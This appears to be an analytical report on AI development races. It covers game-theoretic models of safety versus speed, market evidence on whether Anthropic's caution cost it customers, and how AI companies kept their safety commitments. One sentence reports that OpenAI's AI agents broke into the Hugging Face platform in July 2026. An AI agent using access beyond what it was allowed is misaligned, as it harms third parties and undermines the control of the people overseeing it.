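*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

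Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, A wins by 0.4 to 0.2. If B cuts its safety level to 0.5, it scores 0.5 and wins, but there is a 50% chance of disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

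A team that trims its safety gains a better chance of winning but makes any win more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams. (If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.) Extra teams reduce safety because each has a smaller chance of winning in the first place, and so less to lose by making a win riskier.

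The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's formulas for teams with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know more. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by e. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the winner takes a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot cut safety in response to a close race.

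If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety. Adding teams can then make the race slightly safer, provided capability matters enough to winning, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win against more competitors.

These results depend on the assumption that only the winning team sells anything. The model has no customers who could notice which team was careful, and it assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. It fits a race for a single decisive invention better than it fits companies that share a growing market. Enmity also has a large effect. Halving it to 0.5 cuts the two-team risk with public capabilities from 42% to 23%, and two software companies presumably hate losing to each other less than two hostile governments would.

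### When rivals can react

In that model, the teams choose their safety levels once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A firm that gets ahead of the safety research risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

Suppose profits would grow by 40% a year if both firms raced, and by 20% if they advanced only as fast as safety research did. Both would then prefer the slower pace if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 20% a year. When the risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range, either racing or restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable.

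When firms keep watching each other, information about rivals' capabilities makes restraint easier. If firms can hide new models inside the company for a while, one of them can build up a lead before its rival responds. Publishing capabilities could therefore calm a race between such firms, even though it could provoke a race between teams that make one irrevocable choice. AI companies release models every few months, so their situation is closer to that of firms that keep watching each other.

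Whether firms keep racing also depends on how much they trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and rivals notice it only after a delay. Firms in the model race until disaster if each thinks the other is likely to be a type that never stops. With enough trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. But better monitoring can also tempt a firm to wait until its rival has stopped, so a little more transparency sometimes makes matters worse.

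All this restraint comes from firms' fear of losing their own future profits, so the risk of an accident that killed many outsiders but left the company in business would not produce it. Even the risk of a disaster that hits everyone may not be enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is, because they lose so much by coming second. The models disagree mainly about whether a firm that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too.

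### Cheaper computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the safety tax, the extra cost of a safe AI system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which improves the odds of avoiding a disaster. If a company doubles both budgets, it multiplies those odds by

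2^(α − θβ)

where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the company starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling both budgets cuts that chance to about 74% at θ = 2 but raises it to about 83% at θ = 0.5. For identical companies, more expensive computing makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β, meaning that performance gains outpace safety gains. Jensen and colleagues checked this and their other claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them.

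They also find that very cheap computing for one company can make disaster as unlikely as one wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Subsidising the more careful company doesn't reliably help either, unless it takes safety much more seriously than its rival and only the winner can cause a disaster.

The result about one dominant company depends on the assumption that the prize is fixed. A real company earns more as its model improves, so even one with a comfortable lead has a reason to keep spending on performance. Still, the result suggests that companies a few months apart are less free to be careful than a company with a long lead.

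### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the earlier race model in which careless firms move faster. Before the race, two firms each decide whether to commit to safety, and the agreement takes effect only if both do. A penalty slows down a firm that commits and then cheats, while a firm that refuses to commit can take risks without punishment.

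When careless firms move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two firms earn more in total if both are safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. But, as in the earlier model, carelessness keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78%, because firms copy whoever earns more. Letting firms commit to safety helps most in the lower part of this range, where the most successful firms commit, act safely only if the other firm has committed too, and punish cheats. If punishment costs the punisher too much, some firms commit and then break their commitment.

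The model supports conditional commitments with penalties, but most AI companies have not made commitments of this kind. Firms that act safely whatever their rivals do succeed only at higher levels of risk, and even that depends on the generous assumption that the careless firm loses its whole prize in a disaster while its rival loses nothing. If a careless firm had a 90% chance of causing a disaster, but lost its prize in only half of such disasters because outsiders bore the harm in the other half, its own risk would be 45%, which is in the range where carelessness spreads.

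### Why the market may be gentler

Business customers have their own reasons to want careful suppliers. A bank that uses a model to answer customers doesn't want it to invent interest rates, and the bank can see such mistakes for itself. The safety tax may be small or even negative for this kind of reliability, as Jensen and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often. The argument doesn't extend to filters that mainly protect people other than the customer.

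Customers may also switch less readily than the argument about quick switching implies. Askell and colleagues note that a leading company can create switching costs, for example by becoming part of how a client's staff work. These costs protect a careful company that already has customers but hurt one that delays its launch and has to win customers from competitors.

AI has only a few leading companies, and they can watch one another more easily than thousands of coffee growers can. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually makes the race safer. But the American distillers were also a small group, and their agreement failed because brewers and winemakers had never joined it. A pact among three American AI companies would have the same weakness if their customers could turn to a fourth company in China.

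Cautious companies may find it easier to hire, as Amodei says Anthropic does. Askell and colleagues point out that technology workers have shown they care about the social effects of what they build. This advantage could be larger in AI than in other markets, because a few dozen researchers can matter more to an AI company than a few dozen shop assistants do to a supermarket.

Accidents can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was forced to pause its model training after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The race models that assume carelessness only makes a company faster leave out such interruptions. Askell and colleagues think strict regulation and liability are the most likely reason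 drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Liability works best, though, when a court can identify the company responsible and the company can afford to pay.

They list five things that make firms more willing to cooperate on safety:

- confidence that the other firm will cooperate;
- a large gain when both firms are careful;
- a small loss for a firm that is careful alone;
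- a small gain from exploiting a careful rival;
- a large shared loss when neither firm is careful.

Some invented payoffs show how these interact. Suppose two companies each earn 4 if both are careful and 1 if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and its rival earns 5. Each company then earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. If lawsuits and lost customers cut the 5 to 3, a company can expect to earn more by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a company that is careful alone also earns 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold falls to about 33%. Evidence that careful companies keep their customers could therefore make cooperation easier by reducing the fear of being careful alone.

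AI companies would find it hard to be confident that their competitors will slow down too. Anthropic has said that a pause would require the other leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told the magazine that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. If competitors share his suspicion, they have little reason to slow down in return.

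### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its current models stayed on sale (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so any loss of customers would come later.

To see how large such a loss might be, suppose two companies have equally good models and half the market each. Both improve by one point a week on some scale of quality. One stops for six weeks and falls six points behind. Customers respond to the gap in points according to the same type of formula as in the two-firm example, with a sensitivity of 0.05 per point:

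share of the delayed company = 1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × gap))

The rival's lead could stay at six points, or it could compound, for example by doubling every year, because better models speed up the work on their successors. All these numbers are assumptions.

| Time since the delay | Gap if the lead is constant | Delayed company's share | Gap if the lead compounds | Delayed company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
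| None | 6 points | 43% | 6 points | 43% |
| One year | 6 points | 43% | 12 points | 35% |
| Two years | 6 points | 43% | 24 points | 23% |

After two years, the delay has reduced the company's market share by 7 percentage points in one case and 27 in the other. When a lead compounds, it is not unreasonable for a founder to refuse to wait six weeks.

But accelerating progress does not by itself make a delay compound. Suppose both companies are on the same accelerating path, with quality doubling every year. The delayed company then always reaches each level of quality six weeks after its rival. The gap in points grows, but the rival's model stays about 8% better. If customers care about that percentage, the delayed company's share stops falling. The company drops further behind in time only if something else happens, such as the rival spending its extra revenue on more computing power. The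 delayed company could also catch up by learning from the rival's work, as latecomers in other markets have done. METR's estimate shows that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but if its competitors' models speed up their research just as much, nobody's lead in time grows.

Pausing one activity also doesn't stop all the others. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model to estimate what happens if companies wait before using each new model for their own research. A 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126. The total delay is longer than one waiting period because the wait recurs with each new model, but it stays fairly small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic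 could also fall behind by more than the length of its delay because it moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended.

### What carries over from other markets

Competition in AI probably punishes a delay to a company's main model more than competition in coffee or groceries would, because the leading AI companies are so closely matched. The case for a difference is weaker when customers barely notice a safeguard, since AI companies can absorb its cost or pass it on to customers much as a coffee roaster does.

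| Finding from another market | Should it carry over to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee: a Fair Trade label raised sales by about 10% at unchanged prices | Only in part | AI companies mostly set and check their own standards, and many safeguards protect people other than the buyer |
| Coffee: a $1 price rise cut sales of the cheaper blend by 30% | Yes | Buyers of AI can also find a similar product at the old price |
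| Coffee: new certified growers competed away most of the premium | Probably not | Few companies can afford to train frontier models |
| Emissions: banks kept their share of lending to polluters after their net-zero pledges | Yes, as a warning | An AI company that makes a promise and changes nothing gives its customers no reason to leave |
| Emissions: companies that missed their targets faced almost no penalty | Only in part | Companies report on themselves in both cases, but a serious AI accident is harder to hide than a missed target |
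| Retail: CVS stayed profitable after it dropped tobacco | For refusing a minor use, but not for delaying the main model | Tobacco brought in only 1.6% of CVS's revenue |
| Retail: visits to Walmart recovered within three months | Less likely if a rival's lead compounds | Walmart's groceries did not fall behind while shoppers stayed away |
| Retail: political stands attracted some customers and repelled others | Yes | Buyers of AI have political views too, and governments are among the customers |

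## Have the more cautious AI companies lost customers?

Anthropic has a reputation as the cautious frontier AI company, and it outsold its main rival, OpenAI, in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), while OpenAI's was about $10 billion (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). This counts against the claim that careful companies lose market share, but less than it first appears, because the two companies count revenue differently and Anthropic's growth slowed sharply over the summer, when one of its safeguards was keeping some businesses from using its best models.

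### Who is ahead

Anthropic counts as revenue everything that customers spend on its models through other companies' cloud services, and treats the cloud companies' cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only the part it keeps, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited by 赵 in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*. On the published figures, Anthropic had 63% of the two companies' combined revenue. If the cloud companies' cut were a quarter of Anthropic's revenue (an invented figure), subtracting it would lower Anthropic's share to 56%.

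Anthropic also seems to have been losing share by the end of the quarter. OpenAI's annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, was about $50 billion at the end of September (吕, 2026, *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支*). 赵 cites an outside estimate of $69 billion to $74 billion for Anthropic at the same date. These figures would put Anthropic's share at 58% to 60%, down from 63% for the quarter as a whole.

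Ramp, an American corporate card and expense company, records which of its customers paid for an AI product each month, so its data don't depend on the AI companies' own accounts. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives Anthropic 41% in May 2026 and OpenAI 39%. Begeek calls these market shares, but a business that pays both companies probably counts toward both figures. Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses, and 55.9% of them paid for some AI product in September (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). If about as many did so in May, at least 24% of the businesses were paying both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a business could move most of its spending from one to the other without changing either percentage.

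By August OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic, though Anthropic was still ahead. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, and Begeek both report this from new Ramp data. Begeek infers that businesses switch easily, depending on performance, price and restrictions on data.

Google is hard to place in these comparisons because it sells much of its AI inside search, office software and cloud services. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier. These figures suggest that Anthropic's market share roughly tripled, but the comparison is imprecise because the two growth rates cover different periods and Anthropic also sells to consumers. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if people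 think the market is large and growing.

OpenAI says businesses supply more than half of its revenue, which leaves up to about $5 billion a quarter from consumers. But many people use ChatGPT and Claude without paying, so revenue is a poor measure of which one consumers prefer.

| Measure | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses paying, in Ramp's sample | May 2026 | 41% | 39% | A $20 subscription counts as much as a $20 million contract |
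| Revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion | Anthropic includes the cloud companies' cut |
| Annualised revenue | End of September 2026 | $69–74 billion | About $50 billion | Anthropic's figure is an outside estimate |

### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Blodget (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that revenue barely grew between July and September. 赵 cites an estimate of 3.4% to 6.6% growth a month for August and September, after roughly 30% a month earlier in the year.

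A company can slow down without losing share if its market slows too. 赵 reports that Ramp's data showed businesses using much more AI but spending no more on it, because prices were falling and they were using free-to-download models for more of the work. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending was still almost flat in October, when it rose by 1.65%. In a flat market, a company growing by 3.4% a month is gaining share. So Anthropic may have grown more slowly than OpenAI while still gaining share of the market as a whole.

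In its filing, the company attributes the slowdown partly to price cuts on new models and discounts for large customers, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. Mowshowitz adds that people disliked several of Anthropic's models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that customers may use less AI in the summer. He also lists the 30-day data-retention rule, the only one of these explanations that results from a safety standard.

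A rough calculation limits how much that rule could explain. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter. If it had added as much again in the third, it would have taken in $18.4 billion, $1.4 billion more than it did. Price cuts account for $0.6 billion of the gap, which leaves $0.8 billion for unpopular models, a strong competitor, the summer and the data rule together. The rule could explain more if Anthropic would otherwise have grown even faster. It was in force for the whole quarter and kept away customers that included banks and hospitals, so it is probably the best candidate for a safeguard that reduced an AI company's market share.

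Anthropic's profit also fell, but for other reasons. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company mainly blamed the price of computing power bought at short notice, and recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

### Is Anthropic really the cautious one?

Some of the people who care most about AI safety would dispute that Anthropic is one of the more cautious companies. Days before its shares began trading in November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more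 capable successors. Several safety researchers have also broken with the company, and some of them argue that it pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Critics also object that it dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

Part of the disagreement is about what caution means. A company can test its models thoroughly, filter them heavily and still speed up the race by building the most capable ones. Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to get others to adopt good practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, and by that standard none of the leading companies is cautious.

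An independent safety rating could compare the companies on the same list of practices, but the ranking would depend on how the raters weighed safeguards against restraint. Suppose one company scores 8 out of 10 for safeguards and 3 for restraint, and another scores 5 and 6. With equal weights they tie at 5.5, so a slight change in the weights would decide which company ranks first. Researchers comparing ratings with sales could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same companies.

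Customers may not follow these arguments, so specific decisions that could have reduced a company's sales are better evidence. Anthropic made two large ones in 2026.

### The Pentagon dispute

The US military was already an Anthropic customer when the company refused to let the government use Claude for whatever lawful purpose it chose, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump announced that he was ordering the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

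The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened far more of the company's business. The label is meant for suppliers whose products an enemy could use for spying or sabotage, and it can require military contractors to keep those products out of their work for the Pentagon. So even contractors that had no objection to Anthropic's policy had a reason to choose another model. Other businesses had to consider whether the dispute would spread.

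Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions put billions of dollars of the company's 2026 revenue at risk. Some customers paused deals they were negotiating. Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage, though, because it was asking the courts to overturn those actions.

Nolan reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

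Anthropic's refusal attracted some customers and repelled others, as retailers' political stands did. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and many consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's App Store. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of people deleting ChatGPT from their phones rose by 295% in one day.

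Both figures make the shift in customers look larger than it was. An app's place in the chart depends mostly on recent downloads, not on how many people already use it. Suppose one app has 100 million users and gains 1 million in a week, while another has 10 million and gains 1.5 million. The smaller app ranks first, but its share of the two apps' users rises only from 9.1% to 10.2%. Similarly, if one ChatGPT user in 2,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% jump means about one in 500 deleted it that day. Some of them may have kept using ChatGPT on its website or moved to an app other than Claude.

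ChatGPT was back in first place on the download chart within two weeks. People who had switched to Claude may have stayed, since the chart reflects new downloads, not existing users. But the refusal was no longer bringing in new users as quickly.

The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, which took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the dispute began.

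These figures don't prove Rao wrong, however. If the dispute was going to cost Anthropic $4 billion, spread evenly from March to December, the company would have lost $2.4 billion in the second and third quarters. Without the dispute, its revenue for those six months would have been $31 billion instead of $28.6 billion. A loss of 8% is serious for most companies, but nobody could have seen it in sales that were growing so fast.

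The same $4 billion would have been more than a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, about $10.8 billion. So the warning may have been reasonable when Rao gave it, and the company may then have grown enough to absorb the loss. A company with flat sales would have found the same refusal much harder to survive.

The consumer gains are unlikely to have made up for lost business contracts. Someone who downloads a free app brings in little or no revenue at first, while a single large business can pay millions of dollars a year. But some businesses may also have liked the refusal, perhaps because it suggested that Anthropic would stand by its terms under pressure. Amodei writes that customers' response to a responsible practice sometimes pushes other companies to copy it, but he gives no figures.

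### A training delay and a rising share price

Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay on 30 November 2026. He said that no accident had prompted the decision, and the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Anthropic's shares had started trading on 19 November, so this was the first chance to see how investors reacted to one of its safety decisions.

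Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they closed up 15.86%. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value in a day, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), which also says that some in the market thought the delay had made the company more trustworthy.

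If investors had expected Anthropic to lose many customers because of the delay, its shares should have fallen, although several other things could have pushed them up.

The most obvious is a rumour that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, thinks this was a particularly large factor. The rumours had spread over the weekend, and on Monday Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Shares in security companies jumped the same day, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%, although the training delay gave investors no obvious reason to buy them.

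The shares were also recovering from a bad start. Anthropic sold them at $83, and they soon fell into the $70s during a sell-off of AI companies that followed a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. 정 suggests that some buyers simply wanted a bargain. The shares had begun to recover before the delay became public, rising 10.98% on Friday 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

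| Date | Anthropic's shares | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Began trading after selling at $83 | |
| Following week | Fell into the $70s | AI shares sold off |
| 27 November | Up 10.98% | Nasdaq index up 2.31% |
| 30 November, at the open | Up about 7% | Delay announced; encryption rumours |
| 30 November, at the close | Up 15.86%, to $106.45 | Reuters report on encryption; Nasdaq up 1.45% |
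| 3 December | Record high of $123.18 | More news about encryption |

The wider market explains only a little of Monday's rise in Anthropic's shares. They rose 14.4 percentage points more than expected if they normally moved in step with the Nasdaq, and 13 points more if they normally moved twice as much. Nobody knows which assumption is closer, because event studies usually estimate this relationship from months of earlier prices, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before Monday.

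More than half of the rise came after the market opened, although the delay was already public by then. Large investors may have needed a few hours to consider Amodei's long essay, but the timing makes it more likely that later news caused part of the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that the shares had reached a record high by 3 December as investors weighed further news about cryptography.

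Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn would have left this announcement out of their study of climate pledges, because it coincided with other important news. The delay alone could have lowered the share price by 3%, and the other news could have hidden the fall. Competitors' share prices are also hard to interpret. Alphabet, which owns Google, rose by 7.4% that day, perhaps because investors expected it to win customers from a slower Anthropic, but it also owns part of Anthropic, and many other technology shares rose too.

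Investors may also have ignored the delay because they thought it was small. Lifland reports that researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. If investors saw it the same way, their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to a delay that made Anthropic lose its competitive position.

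It is also unclear whether Anthropic gave anything up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception. Outsiders can't check the original schedule, so they can't measure the delay.

In the other part of the announcement, Amodei calls for a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It may have chosen the shorter wait because this is only an experiment, or because it feared falling behind. Lifland's group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. If competition explains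 why Anthropic chose the shorter wait, it reduced the estimated delay by about six weeks.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks to their business, and Anthropic's prospectus describes them in about 94 pages. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns its own safety measures could slow it down, and that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court. It also warns that customers may delay buying, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

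These warnings are the closest Anthropic has come to officially admitting that its caution could lose it customers. But shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a risk, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The passages Nolan quotes show that Anthropic considers these losses possible, but not how likely or how large it thinks they would be.

The prospectus also says that a catastrophe involving AI could cause more damage than any one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. If Anthropic believes this, some of its safety spending protects its shareholders as well as the public, and would make sense even if the company lost a few customers because of it.

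According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it announced the six-week delay, so he was at least partly wrong. Longer delays would still be difficult under this plan, because a company that waits to use its newest model for research is holding back the tool it expects to rely on to compete.

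Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from shareholders who dislike such decisions. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic states in the filing that a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors therefore can't vote to weaken the company's safety policies. They can still sell their shares, though, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise money and to attract staff paid partly in shares.

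Investors still asked for more shares than Anthropic was selling, according to Rike and Buchanan. These investors may have thought that the company's caution cost it little, or that its growth would outweigh the cost. They may also have expected it to become less cautious once it had shareholders to please.

### What one successful company can show

Anthropic turned down a powerful customer, faced a government campaign against it and still took in more revenue than OpenAI. A company can therefore refuse business on principle without collapsing, though Anthropic might have been larger if it had been less careful.

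The formula for two competing firms shows why. Suppose buyers would pay $2 more for Anthropic's model than for its rival's because it writes better software, but would pay 50 cents to avoid its safeguards. At equal prices and the same sensitivity as before, Anthropic gets 68% of the market. Without the safeguards it would get 73%, so they reduce its share by five percentage points even though it still leads comfortably. If its model were only as good as its rival's, the same safeguards would leave it with 44%, and people would say it lost because it was too careful.

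Changes in Anthropic's share over time are a little more informative than its size. It gained share in the first half of 2026, mostly after it had refused the Pentagon's terms, and seems to have lost some to OpenAI in the third quarter. Its general reputation for caution can't easily explain both the gain and the loss. The data-retention rule is a more likely cause of the loss because it took effect shortly before the slowdown, but so did the discounts, and OpenAI had a strong new model.

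Anthropic could test this with its own records by comparing customers whose no-storage agreements barred them from using its strongest models with customers who had no such agreement. If the first group's spending fell behind after June and caught up once Anthropic offered exemptions, the rule probably caused the gap. Unpopular models, summer holidays and a better rival should have affected both groups, although banks and hospitals might have responded differently from other businesses. This comparison would give the cost of one safeguard in dollars, which none of the revenue figures can show.

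## Have AI companies kept their commitments under competition?

By the end of 2024, AI companies could show that they had done about half of what they promised the White House. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. They searched each company's own publications and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

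### What the scores show

The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

Companies did best on marking AI-made audio and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because most companies with no models that generate audio or images got full marks anyway. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

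Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. A company could score zero and still protect its weights, because the companies had not promised to publish their security measures and have good reasons to keep some of them secret. But outsiders can't tell whether such a company has excellent security or none.

Companies seem to have been most willing to keep the commitments that helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which also served to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government, through agreements that let a US agency test their models.

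It is hard to tell from these scores whether competition weakened the promises. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The six include the companies competing hardest to build the best models, so strong competition doesn't always prevent compliance. But these companies also have more staff to write safety documents, and several low scorers barely build models. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell which companies would have done the same things without promising to.

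The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the promised safety frameworks were due by February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), cites a tracker that civil-society researchers released just after the deadline. Of the original 16 companies, six had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

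Nine months later, eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the 12 that had, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Many companies met the deadline with vague documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing framework for each criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger promises were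 possible.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Vague wording also makes conduct difficult to judge, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause hasn't broken its commitment if it doesn't pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the newest grades. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies' policies and conduct, using evidence up to early June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI and xAI did worse than in the previous edition, and Meta did slightly better.

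The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries, so its grades may be harsh. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers build in their own safety controls. The finding about pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. Anthropic, for example, has kept every version of its policy online.

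### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities. It would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep access to the models they were already using.

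This commitment was almost entirely unilateral. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic said in a footnote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such risks. It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

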